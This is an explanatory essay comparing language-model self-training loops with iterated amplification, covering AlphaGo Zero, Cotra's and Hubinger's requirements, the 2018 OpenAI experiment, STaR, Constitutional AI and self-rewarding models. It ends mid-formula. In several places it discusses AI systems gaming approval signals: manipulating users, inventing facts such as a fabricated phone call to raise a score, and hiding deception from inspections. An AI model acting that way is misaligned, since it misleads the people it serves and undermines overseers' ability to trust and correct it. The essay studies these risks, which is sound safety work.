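# Self-training in language-model post-training compared with iterated amplification: dropped safeguards and the risk of value drift

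## What do self-training and iterated amplification have in common?

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a proposal for building very capable AI in small repeated steps. A human directs each step, and each step should leave the system's goals unchanged. The proposal's main author is Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher.

AI developers already use self-training. A language model produces answers, some procedure selects or improves them, and the developer trains the next version of the model on the result. Iterated amplification has the same outward form, since both methods use extra computation to get better answers and then train a model to give those answers with less computation. They differ in who directs the extra computation and who judges the results. The resemblance is clear, but it is much less clear whether that difference changes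 what a model values after many repetitions.

### Training after text prediction

To build a large language model, developers first train a neural network to predict text, using an enormous quantity of writing. The resulting "base model" can plausibly continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training is all later training, meant to make the model useful and well behaved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Before that, most gains came from larger models and larger initial training runs. Self-training combines the two newer sources of progress by using extra computation to produce better answers and post-training to make the model give such answers routinely.

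The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation needs only a judgement that one answer is better than another, and training makes answers like the better one more likely. In the best-known related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people make those judgements. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with a program that runs a unit test or compares the answer with a known solution. This kind of training signal is called a verifiable reward.

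All of this once required a great deal of human writing and grading. Synthetic data, meaning training data that a model wrote or graded, removes much of that labour. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that once a model writes the examples for supervised fine-tuning, the burden of checking for bias shifts from the human annotators to the upstream "teacher" model. In a self-training loop, the teacher is an earlier version of the model being trained.

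Distillation trains a model to give directly the answers that a more computationally intensive process produced, usually a bigger model. It can require very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from state-of-the-art systems. It also notes that distillation cannot push the frontier forward by itself, because it needs a teacher that already exists. Self-training and iterated amplification both get around this limit by building a temporary teacher out of the student. Amplification means giving a model many attempts at a question, more time, or copies of itself to consult, so that together they may produce a better answer than one call to the model would. This stronger teacher exists only while the extra computation is running, but its answers can be used as a training set.

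In Christiano's proposal, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its overseers want. The overseer is whoever or whatever supplies the training signal. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines alignment more broadly, as using capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user or society. The narrower sense does not require competence, so an aligned assistant can still write a poor letter because it lacks skill. This sense is harder to apply when the overseer is itself a model, because what that model "wants" depends on its training.

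### The pattern in AlphaGo Zero

The clearest example of the loop is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned Go without any human games to copy. Given a board position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates which player will win.

The network guesses a move quickly, but early in training its guesses are bad. So the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores how the game might continue, rather than playing the first guess. The network's move probabilities steer the search towards plausible continuations, and its win estimate lets the search assess a position without playing the game to the end. The search usually settles on a much better move than the network's first guess.

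The network is then trained so that its move probabilities predict the move the search chose and its win estimate predicts who won. Afterwards it can approximate in a single pass what previously took 1,600 search steps. The search remains useful because it uses the network, so a better network improves the search and gives the next round a higher target. In principle the process stops at a fixed point, where running the search no longer changes the network's output. Long before reaching such a point, AlphaGo Zero had won 100 games to nil against the earlier version that defeated a human champion.

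If M(t) is the model after t rounds, one round looks like this:

M(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(M(t)))

In AlphaGo Zero, M is the network, Amplify is the tree search, and Distill is training the network on the search's choices. The formula does not restrict what Amplify and Distill can be.

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), Christiano treats AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept for an alignment strategy. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and nobody knows how to write one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead starts with a way to improve its current player and applies it repeatedly. If someone found a way to improve a system while preserving its alignment, repeating it could produce a system that is both powerful and aligned. That method would have to replace tree search, which would not preserve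 alignment if it were aimed at a simple goal in the real world, because optimising hard for a slightly wrong goal can go badly wrong.

In Go, unlike most tasks, the rules also determine who won each game, however wrong the network's predictions are. A reader commenting on Christiano's post pointed out that this keeps the move probabilities from departing from reality altogether. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense better grounded than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. The contrast is at least as strong with a language model that grades its own prose. The analogy explains how a loop can gain strength, but the stability of the Go program is poor evidence that loops without an objective outcome will be stable.

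### One letter, written twice

Suppose a housing association officer has to write to a tenant who has fallen three months behind on her rent after an illness. The letter should get her to pay, or to agree to a payment plan, without frightening or humiliating her.

Under iterated amplification, the officer has a model that can already do small office tasks about as she would. She asks one copy to read the correspondence and list what the tenant has already explained. Another copy works out an instalment plan, but she rejects it because it assumes overtime the tenant can no longer work, and asks again. A third copy marks any sentences in her draft that sound like threats. She changes two and leaves one in, because the tenant needs to know that the debt has consequences. The finished letter is better than the model could have written alone, and probably better than she could have written in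 the same afternoon.

In the Amplify step, the officer works with the copies. The Distill step uses many such cases to train a new model to write, in one go, the letter the whole group would have reached. In the next round, the officer works with copies of the new model, gives them larger parts of the job and takes on harder cases.

In the self-training version, the developer gives the model the same request and generates thirty-two drafts, then prompts the same model to score each one for clarity, tact and likely effect. The developer fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring draft, along with the top drafts from thousands of other requests, or pairs high-scoring drafts with low-scoring ones and uses preference optimisation. Sampling and scoring are the Amplify step, and fine-tuning is the Distill step. In the next round, the new model both writes and scores the drafts.

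This counts as amplification, because the best of thirty-two drafts is normally better than a single draft if the scores at least roughly track quality. There is reason to think they often do. *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical treatment of the practice, starts from the observation that models are often better at verifying answers than at producing them. It describes training as a way to do a compute-heavy search for good answers only once. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports three rounds of training with the model as judge, using Llama 2 70B, an openly available model.

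The finished letters might be identical in the first round. What differs is where the human stands. Christiano's version of the formula has an extra term:

M(t+1) = Distill(Amplify(H, M(t)))

where H is the human who decides what to delegate, what to believe and what to throw away. In the self-training version H has left the inside of the step. People still choose the scoring instruction, and they can read a sample of the winning letters if they care to. But nobody notices the overtime problem unless the scoring prompt happens to pick it up, and a letter built on that mistake can go into the training set with a high score.

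### Where the comparison came from

People had grouped these methods together before their resemblance drew much attention. In May 2022, harsimony's LessWrong post *Bootstrapping Language Models* described a loop in which a model writes short stories, someone or something picks the good ones, and the model trains on them. Harsimony argued that the quality of the filter limits how much the model can improve, and that improvement stops once the filter rates every story equally good.

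Replying to harsimony, the pseudonymous writer gwern grouped iterated amplification with expert iteration (the general name for AlphaGo Zero's method) and self-distillation, and thought the filter mattered less than where new information comes from. A Go program can compute new information because the rules contain all the complexity of the game, but no amount of thinking will tell a model the gender of a French noun it never saw in training. On gwern's account, sampling twenty answers and training on the most common one adds no information, but it can still help by strengthening a good pattern the model already had among many worse ones. This works about once, apart from some tidying up. The argument is about skill, and gives little indication of what the same strengthening does to a model's values if the pattern is undesirable.

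A few months later Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) published almost exactly the procedure that gwern had described, in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. They had a model with 540 billion parameters (adjustable weights) write many chains of reasoning for each question in a set without answers. They treated the majority answer to each question as correct and fine-tuned the model on the chains that reached it, so the training used no correct answers from outside. Accuracy rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on a test of grade-school mathematics problems and from 78.2% to 83.0% on a reading-comprehension test.

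The paper first appeared anonymously, and within about a week it had a discussion thread on LessWrong, *Large Language Models Can Self-improve*. One commenter welcomed the result and thought improvement through human language preferable to the alternatives, partly because anyone can read the generated training data and see in which direction a step will push the model. Another compared Huang and colleagues' method, in which a language model reasons about a question and is then trained on its conclusion, to iterated amplification, in which simulated humans reason about a problem and a new model is trained on their conclusions. This commenter added that the two correspond only as far as the original model behaves like a simulation of a person.

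The comparison depends mostly on that condition. A base model trained on human writing does imitate human reasoning to some extent, so the comparison has some basis. But a majority vote among its samples is a fixed rule, with nobody in the housing officer's role, and each further round of training on selected outputs gives less reason to regard the model as a simulated human. The commenter considered the question open and suggested that sceptics of amplification could now run experiments, looking for capabilities that failed to scale or amplified systems that turned out misaligned.

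Even the most favourable commenter in the thread was cautious about repeated rounds. Reading one round's data shows where that round will lead, they wrote, but how several rounds compound is "a different matter". They added that people who teach themselves without being able to tell good attempts from bad sometimes become physics cranks, increasingly confident in a useless system. Another participant searched the paper for any mention of multiple iterations and found none, so the published gains appear to describe only M(1) and can't show whether something similar happens in later rounds.

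Loops of this kind have since become common practice. Christiano's proposal set conditions on both amplification and distillation, and on the human who takes part in amplification. Nobody has shown at scale that those conditions can be met or that they would suffice, so omitting them is a less serious fault than removing safeguards known to work. Which conditions have developers dropped, and what has replaced them? If developers keep repeating the round without them, does the model drift, meaning that its values or behavioural tendencies change in ways nobody chose, or does it stabilise?

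## What did iterated amplification require of each step, and of the human?

Christiano's formula has two steps, Amplify and Distill, and the scheme is only as safe as the procedures used for each. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, listed what the two procedures would need in a short summary, which habryka (2018) recommended to LessWrong readers that March in *Explanation of Paul's AI-Alignment agenda by Ajeya Cotra*. She wrote that both procedures rely on capabilities nobody yet had. In *Prize for probable problems*, which offered a prize for objections, Christiano wrote that his vision had a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces, and that it was unclear whether these could be resolved.

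### Narrow and broad training

Cotra starts from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants an AI personal assistant, and the learner could in principle do the job far better than any human. Nobody can write down "be a good personal assistant" as an exact objective, so the developer has to train on a substitute. Cotra orders the possible substitutes from broad to narrow.

In one broad method, the developer lets the learner act and occasionally rewards it according to how satisfied people are with the eventual consequences, and the learner maximises the total reward it expects in future. In another, the learner infers people's deep long-term values from their behaviour and acts on them. Both methods are attractive because the learner can find strategies that no human would have thought of. But the objective it pursues is a substitute for what people want, and the substitute is never quite right.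 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of satisfaction ratings, which are easy to collect and normally track whether a service benefits people. A system that optimises the ratings hard enough may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into rating it highly.

At the narrow end, the learner imitates an expert doing the task, or infers only what the expert wants in the short run by assuming that the expert's actions are roughly sensible ways of getting it, or has a person score each choice as it is made by how reasonable it looks. Cotra thought these signals safer because they keep the learner within the range of known human behaviour. A person who scores individual emails can mark down a manipulative one even if it would have worked, whereas a reward for results would favour it. She claims only that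 narrow training significantly reduces the risk of misalignment, and a learner restricted to what people already do cannot become much better than people.

The line between narrow and broad is less firm than it looks. A commenter on Cotra's summary wondered whether a learner that people score for reasonable actions would bring about situations in which some action looks especially reasonable, like a villain who creates a public threat in order to be seen defeating it. One reply proposed scoring each step by the change in how good the situation seems. If V(s) is a person's judgement of situation s, the reward for moving from s(0) to s(1) is V(s(1)) − V(s(0)), so the villain loses as much by creating the threat as he gains by removing it. But over a long run these differences add up:

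[V(s(1)) − V(s(0))] + [V(s(2)) − V(s(1))] + … + [V(s(T)) − V(s(T−1))] = V(s(T)) − V(s(0))

A learner that maximises the sum is therefore maximising the value of the final situation, which is the broad objective again. To prevent this, the learner was supposed to look only a short way ahead, and the person was supposed to judge actions she understood instead of waiting to see their results. On this account, a signal is narrow if its horizon is short and the judge understands what she is judging, whether the method is called imitation or reinforcement learning.

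### From A[0] to A[1]

Cotra asks how to build a system far more capable than the best humans if the only training that looks safe produces copies of humans. Her answer, following Christiano, begins with a human H who trains a model, A[0], by imitation or some other narrow technique. She assumes much stronger imitation than existed in 2018, good enough for A[0] to write emails, arrange meetings and follow English instructions about as well as H.

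A[0] can't do anything that H can't, but it is faster and many copies can run at once, so H delegates to them much as the housing officer did. Cotra uses Amplify(H, A[0]) to mean H working with the copies and any aids, such as an external memory.

This arrangement then takes over H's place as overseer and trains A[1], again by a narrow technique. H and copies of A[1] together oversee A[2], and so on. Cotra's pseudocode puts the formula with the human term into a loop:

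```
def IDA(H):
    A <- random initialization
    repeat:
        A <- Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

The code starts from a random model and the description starts from a trained assistant, but the two are consistent. A random model gives H no useful help, so on the first pass Amplify(H, A) amounts to H working alone, and distilling it is ordinary imitation of H. This produces A[0], the trained assistant in the description.

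Two notes in the pseudocode limit which procedures can be used for Distill and Amplify. Distill must use narrow, robust techniques to train a model on a task the overseer already understands how to perform. Amplify must be an interactive process in which a human, H, uses many calls to the model to do better than H could alone. New ability should therefore come only from Amplify, where a person is present, and Distill should only make that ability more efficient to use. In place of AlphaGo Zero's fixed tree search, Cotra's scheme uses a series of decisions by H, which may differ for every question.

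A commenter on the summary worked out how quickly the group of simulated people grows. Say the starting model is as useful as a rock, and each amplified system consists of one human with two copies of the current model. If the model after t rounds imitates a group of N(t) people, then

N(t+1) = 1 + 2N(t), with N(0) = 0, so N(t) = 2^t − 1

After ten rounds the model imitates 1,023 people working together, though the human consults only two copies of the model in each round. This assumes that every distillation is perfect and that people passing notes to each other can accomplish more as their number grows.

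Cotra names three properties that seem necessary, though she thinks they are probably not sufficient.

The distillation step requires narrow techniques that can train a much faster model to behave as an aligned agent H would have behaved. The training must not lose important parts of what H values or introduce "misaligned optimisation", meaning some process in the system that works towards a goal H does not share.

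Amplification must also preserve alignment, so there must be some way of calling an aligned model many times that reliably avoids misaligned optimisation. Many aligned copies could add up to something misaligned. Suppose the housing officer asks her copies to produce ten thousand letters and returns the one that a further copy finds most convincing. Every copy is doing what she asked, but the process as a whole selects for convincing text, and it may pick a letter that convinces by misleading.

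The last requirement is that at least some human experts can keep amplifying themselves to arbitrarily high ability. Cotra divides this into two claims. The first is that anyone above a certain threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given unlimited time and memory and assistants as able as herself. The second is that some experts are above that threshold. If either claim is false, the scheme may still be safe, but it stops improving at some level, and developers who want more will turn to other methods. When Cotra wrote, Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence on amplification and on this claim about experts.

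She was less worried about the cost of running the finished system, since it is just another neural network with weights tuned in an unusual way. It was less clear whether anyone could afford to train it, and that question affects the rest of the scheme because the expensive part of training is H's attention.

### Imitating the overseer or earning its approval

Cotra's description allows two quite different kinds of Distill. A[n+1] can learn to imitate the answers that H and her copies of A[n] gave, or it can learn to give answers that they score highly. One commenter on the summary thought the imitating version was safe and the scoring version was not, and asked for separate names so that people would stop confusing them.

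*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares "imitative" and "approval-based" amplification by asking where each would end up with unlimited data, model size and training time. Imitative amplification approaches a huge tree of people, each of whom answers a question by putting smaller questions to the people below. Christiano calls this tree HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks there is a reasonable hope of making the tree safe because it consists entirely of people, whom the developers can choose and instruct. He grants that these people might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose.

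Approval-based amplification approaches a tree in which humans alternate with models. Each model gives the answer that will most please a human who is consulting an earlier model. A guarantee for the top model requires some account of all the others, and Hubinger thinks it quite possible that they game the approval signal. The damage might take a long time to show, because a compelling idea can earn high approval and turn out to be empty when somebody tries it.

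A model trained to imitate the housing officer learns to write the letter that she and her assistants would have written, while a model trained to get her approval learns to write the letter she would rate highest. The second letter may well be better, since people often recognise good wording that they could not have produced. But suppose a draft mentions a phone call, which never happened, in which the tenant accepted the plan. If the officer has no record to check, the invention makes the letter stronger and raises its score.

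Hubinger points out that one way to close the gap is to have the human work out her own answer before seeing the model's, and then base her approval on how close the two are. In the limit, this recovers the tree of people. The weakness, which Hubinger has also acknowledged, is that the human still reads the model's answer before rating it, and reading it may change her mind about what counts as close.

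Christiano did not require the distillation step to use imitation. When William_S (2019) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that he usually pictured the scheme with imitation, Christiano replied in the comments that he usually had reinforcement learning in mind as the distillation method. One reason he gave elsewhere is that a model that cannot match its teacher exactly may do badly by trying to mimic it, and would do better to give the best answer it can. In iterated amplification the teacher is a growing team, so a model of fixed size will eventually fall behind it.

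William_S went further and argued that the two versions come to much the same thing. Let M1 be the current model, M2 the amplified system that oversees it, and Y a question. Under reinforcement learning, M1 proposes an answer X, M2 rates it, and training changes the weights in the direction

(M2's rating of X) × ∇ log p(X)

where p(X) is the probability that M1 gives X. Highly rated answers become more likely. Under imitation, the human inside M2 may do whatever she likes, and one thing she may do is go through many candidate answers, ask her assistants to rate each one, and hand over the best for M1 to imitate. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both procedures end at the answer that M2 rates highest.

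Wei Dai and Rohin Shah replied that this was not imitation in the usual sense. If the amplified human searches only a little because she thinks a longer search would be dangerous, a good imitator should reproduce her restraint. William_S agreed that one could instruct her to search only a little, but he thought it might be hard to do so and keep the system capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe limited search looks like. I take the disagreement to be about what imitation provides by itself. It passes on whatever the human did, whether she searched cautiously or handed over the winner of an unrestricted search, so the safety of the imitative version depends on what happens inside Amplify.

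Wei Dai worried that if M2 overrates certain bad answers, long training will teach M1 to give them. M1 will sooner or later produce one by chance, and its high rating will make it more likely, until M1 gives it regularly. William_S agreed, and thought both versions had the problem. He hoped that M2 could spend more computation on each answer as the number of sampled answers grew, so that it would never accept a bad one, but he called this hope an IOU. Christiano suggested penalising M1 for moving too far from an attempted imitation. He also doubted that avoiding reinforcement learning would help for long, because a competitive system has to be able to search for the highest-rated action anyway. Wei Dai answered that an overseer can fit a search to the situation and decide how many candidates are safe to try, whereas a training algorithm searches blindly. Wei Dai's argument seems to me the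 better one, at least where a person is actually making those decisions.

More recently, Cohen and Hutter defended the claim about imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, rebutting six arguments that advanced imitation learners would cause human extinction. Their claim covers only systems that do nothing but imitate. In a related discussion, one participant described a Pac-Man player that learns from people who were all kind to the ghosts, and said it would quickly stop being kind if it then trained on the game's score. The safety of the initial imitation is no evidence about what later training does.

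### The 2018 experiment

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the scheme into a working algorithm at OpenAI. In it, an expert H breaks questions into smaller ones, a model X learns to answer questions, and a second model H′ learns to predict what H would do.

To answer a question Q, H asks X a subquestion, uses the answer to choose the next one, and gives a final answer to Q after a fixed number of subquestions. The system stores the whole exchange, and H′ trains on these records until it can choose subquestions and combine answers as H would. H′ then takes H's place and answers many new questions by the same procedure with X's help, and X trains on the resulting pairs of question and answer.

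All of this runs in parallel, without separate rounds. Because X keeps changing, H′ keeps receiving new kinds of subanswers, so Christiano and colleagues have to keep collecting decisions from H throughout training. H′ is meant to save H's time, since learning how someone divides a problem should take far fewer examples than learning to solve it.

At first X answers at random, so its answers don't help H. But H can answer some questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X is reliable on the easiest questions, H can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them into easier questions for X, and X learns those answers too. X never catches up with the system it is copying, because that system improves whenever X does.

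Expert iteration uses a search that optimises an external objective such as winning. Christiano and colleagues removed that objective and left only H's way of splitting questions and combining answers, which they say usually involves both facts and value judgements. In their example of choosing between two designs for a public transport system, copies of X might estimate construction costs, forecast demand, or identify groups of passengers whom a route would serve badly. Somebody then has to decide how much a badly served neighbourhood counts against a cheaper tunnel. Christiano and colleagues hope that X learns those weightings from H while it learns to make the estimates. They say the human must be involved because no other part of the system specifies what a good answer is.

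They tested the algorithm on five problems from computer science.

| Task | Question for the model | Queries to H during training |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64, most of which depend on earlier ones? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a given point, in a set of separate trees with 64 points? | 20,000 |
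| Shortest path | How many steps separate two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over every six-digit binary string that fits a pattern? | 10,000 |

The shuffle shows how a decomposition works. To find where item x is after twenty shuffles, H asks X where x is after ten, and X answers y. H then asks where y would be after ten and gives X's reply as the final answer. For twenty-one shuffles, H also looks up the effect of one more shuffle. Two or three shuffles require only lookups, so X can learn those from H alone, and each longer sequence depends on sequences about half as long.

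The shortest-path task is closer to current self-training because it generates two candidates and lets the model choose between them. To find the first step of a route, H asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second by asking X again or picking a random neighbouring point. H checks, without relying on the model, that both suggestions are neighbours of the starting point. If they are, H asks X for the distance from each to the destination and keeps the nearer one.

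X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than an identical model trained on the correct answers. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to match that model while using less information, and did not expect to beat it. H had to supply only tens of thousands of decompositions, whereas training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, iterated amplification needed about twice the computation per question, because H′ and X had to produce each training answer together.

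In these experiments, H was a program that Christiano and colleagues wrote to split up tasks, rather than a person, and they say the results do not show whether humans can decompose interesting real tasks. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), explains that using an actual human introduces complications and that the team planned to do so later. It also says the full method assumes that the human can identify clear smaller parts of a task, for instance by dividing the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how these interact. The human must also be able to do the smallest parts herself, such as judging whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

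So the experiment did not test the safety claim. A shuffle has an objectively right answer, H's program encoded that answer without error, and X had no values to lose. The experiment is evidence that a model can improve by training on targets it helps to produce, without ever seeing a correct final answer and without the process becoming unstable. When H asked one of the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle puts an item, the system gave the true answer without consulting X, so every chain of reasoning ended in a fact. A language model writing letters would lack that support. Christiano and colleagues also took X's subanswers from a running average of its recent versions, after early tests suggested that this made training steadier.

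The training curves also show a small reason for caution. X was always somewhat less accurate than the system it imitated. That system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X was at the level below, because a correct answer required several correct subanswers. These losses in accuracy stayed small here, where H was perfect and the facts at the lowest level were reliable.

### Who counts as the human, and who checks the model

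Iterated amplification required human decisions for the model to learn from, and new ones as the model changed, but it did not require a person in every call. Christiano and colleagues expected that a sophisticated X might eventually take over even the job of thinking up useful subquestions. Hubinger notes that the model can play H a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and considers the result effectively the same. Without new human decisions, however, the predictor H′ in the 2018 algorithm would have been working with subanswers unlike any it had learned from.

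Hubinger also adds a step that Cotra's pseudocode leaves out. Each time the system being imitated changes, the human and the model together inspect the learner for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. They use transparency tools, which partly reveal what a network is computing, and inputs designed to provoke failures. This timing ensures that the overseer is always at least as strong as anything the learner has imitated.

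This does not quite guarantee that the overseer is stronger than the learner. The learner may find a more compact way of doing what its teachers did and surpass them, and Hubinger thinks it must do something like this for the method to be practical. Even a stronger overseer might fail if hiding something in a network is easier than finding it. Hubinger considers training directly against the overseer's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, which could prevent deception from arising. But the learner might then learn to pass the inspection without having the property the inspection was meant to detect.

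Between them, Cotra's conditions, the 2018 algorithm and Hubinger's inspections place seven requirements on the process.

1. An aligned start. The model that enters the first round already tries to do what its overseer wants. Cotra's A[0] gets there by imitating H on work that H can do herself.

2. Human-directed amplification. A person decides what to delegate, which answers to believe and how to combine them. A predictor may stand in for her if it keeps learning from her new decisions.

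3. Amplification that adds no misaligned optimisation. Many calls to an aligned model must not combine into a process with some other aim, such as a long search for whatever a fallible judge rates highest.

4. Narrow distillation. The new model learns to do what its overseer already understands how to do, without losing important parts of what the overseer values. Cotra's examples are imitation and step-by-step approval. Christiano's preference for reinforcement learning makes this the most disputed item, and a short horizon matters more to it than the name of the algorithm.

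5. No external reward. The objective comes from the way H combines answers, because for the hard tasks any score that someone could write down is likely to be a flawed substitute. Where a program can check the answer exactly, Christiano and colleagues regard the training signal as trivial to produce, and the case for this requirement is much weaker.

6. An overseer more capable than the learner. The amplified system has to be able to understand and judge what the new model does, including what it might be hiding.

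7. Measures against rare failures. A model can behave well on almost every input and very badly on a few. Hubinger's inspections are one such measure, and Christiano's "reliability amplification", in which several copies solve the same subproblem and check one another, is another.

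## How do current pipelines train a model on its own outputs?

The requirements don't specify how a model gets its better answers or how the next model learns from them. Five designs for these steps recur in published work, and many pipelines combine two or more.

| Design | What amplifies | What selects | What the next model learns | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping correct answers | Many attempts per question | A known answer, or a fixed scoring model | To reproduce the successful attempts | Training data; in some versions also weights |
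| Constitutional AI | Critique and revision | A model applying written principles | Revised answers, then what a preference model scores highly | Nothing, since the published recipe runs once |
| Self-rewarding | Several attempts per request | The same model, acting as judge | To favour its best answer over its worst | Weights, and with them the judge |
| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | Many long attempts | Mostly a program | To make successful attempts likelier | Weights, sometimes passed on through another model |
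| Self-distillation | A demonstration in the prompt | Nothing is thrown away; the prompted model weighs every word | To answer as if it had seen the demonstration | Weights, and a teacher that follows them |

The last column matters most for drift, because changes in a model can build up only if they persist from one round to the next. If every round restarts from a fixed model, a new tendency survives only through the training examples, but if the weights carry over, it persists unless later training undoes it.

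### Keeping the answers that turn out right

The oldest design uses questions whose answers the developer already knows. Its best-known early version is STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question, and STaR keeps the reasoning if the answer is right. If the answer is wrong, STaR gives the model the correct one as a hint and asks for reasoning that leads to it. If the model then gets the right answer, STaR adds that reasoning to the training set without the hint. Zelikman and colleagues fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the whole set in each round, so only the examples carried over, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next round's reasoning.

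Sampling many answers and discarding those that fail a check is a form of rejection sampling. Suppose the question is how many months a tenant needs to repay a £1,350 debt at £75 a month. The model tries eight times, and three attempts give the right answer, 18. Two of them divide 1,350 by 75. The third adds a month's rent that isn't in the question, then cancels it out with a subtraction error. All three go into the training set because the filter checks only the final number. But the answer key comes from outside the model, so the filter rejects a wrong final answer however often the model repeats it. The majority vote that Huang and colleagues used needs no answer key, but it lacks this protection.

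Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST, extends the method to tasks with no single right answer. A separate reward model, which stays fixed throughout, scores the samples, and the good ones join the training set. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that a related approach, adding only good examples to the training data, did not help, but training on pairs of better and worse answers did. This result is one reason later designs rely so heavily on comparisons.

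### Constitutional AI

Responses to harmful requests can't be checked against an answer key, and collecting human judgements of them is slow and unpleasant. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had a model make those judgements using a short list of written principles called a constitution.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" starts with an assistant that people had trained only to be helpful, and which often complied with harmful requests. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. A prompt then tells the assistant to identify whatever is harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking the network would invade the neighbour's privacy. Another prompt tells it to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and the new version advises against the idea. The researchers repeated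 the critique and rewrite four times for each request, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes helped a little more. Bai and colleagues found many of the critiques inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions that followed were generally still less harmful. Large models did about as well when asked to revise without a critique. The researchers kept the critiques because they give people some view of the model's reasoning.

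They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with the helpful assistant's replies to ordinary requests. Of the 182,831 harmful requests, people had written 42,496 and a model had written the rest.

The fine-tuned model next wrote pairs of answers to the harmful requests. A separate model, usually a pretrained one with no assistant training, compared each pair in a multiple-choice question that included a randomly chosen principle. One principle was to choose the reply that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The probabilities this feedback model assigned to options A and B became the label, so a doubtful case might be labeled 60 to 40. Bai and colleagues trained a preference model, which scores single answers, on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then pushed the fine-tuned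 model towards answers that the preference model scored highly.

Bai and colleagues had some grounds for trusting the feedback model. On 438 difficult comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, larger models chose the better answer more often, and step-by-step reasoning improved the larger ones further. The trend suggested that models above 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on human labels. But step-by-step reasoning also made the feedback model nearly certain of every choice, which led the trained assistant to give more extreme replies. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the feedback model's probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent.

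Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human feedback. With too much training, it became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added comforting stock phrases to its replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Presumably the preference model had learned to associate kind words with good answers, so further optimisation added them even where they didn't fit.

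People still wrote the principles for this recipe, in a way Bai and colleagues admit was fairly ad hoc, and supplied all the judgements of helpfulness. The recipe runs through its stages once, with no second round in which the finished assistant writes or grades data for its successor. Bai and colleagues thought AI supervision could scale only if the supervisor's ability kept pace with that of the model it supervised and the supervisor stayed aligned.

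A follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), used written principles to discourage particular problematic traits, and also tried cutting the constitution down to a single principle about doing what is best for humanity. A single principle takes less work to write but, as the paper acknowledges, it leaves important questions of value to an opaque model.

### One model that writes and grades

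Self-rewarding training, the method that graded the housing officer's thirty-two drafts, removes the separate judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* starts from Llama 2 70B and a small set of human data, consisting of 3,200 requests with good answers written by people and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, the team had a model write justifications and scores for answers that people had already ranked, and kept those whose scores agreed with the human ranking. Fine-tuning on all this data produced M1, which agreed with human rankings on 78.7% of test pairs, against 65.1% for a model trained without the grading examples.

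In the next round, M1 writes four answers to each new request and grades each one out of five. The grading prompt awards points for relevance, for covering a substantial part of the question, for usefulness, for a clear reply in the manner of an AI assistant, and for an expert, engaging answer tailored to the user. None of the five criteria explicitly covers whether the answer is true or could cause harm. Because scores vary between attempts, M1 grades each answer three times and averages the scores. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair unless their scores are equal.

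The following round is an illustration with invented numbers, using the letter to the tenant in arrears.

| Draft | Character | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accurate but curt | 3, 3, 4 | 3.33 |
| B | Long and warm, with a repayment plan that relies on overtime she can't work | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 |
| C | Threatens eviction in the first line and offers no plan | 2, 2, 3 | 2.33 |
| D | Short, kind and accurate | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

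The pair is B over C, and drafts A and D drop out. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference optimisation that adjusts the model from the pairs themselves without building a separate reward model. For this pair the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ(β × [Δ(B) − Δ(C)])

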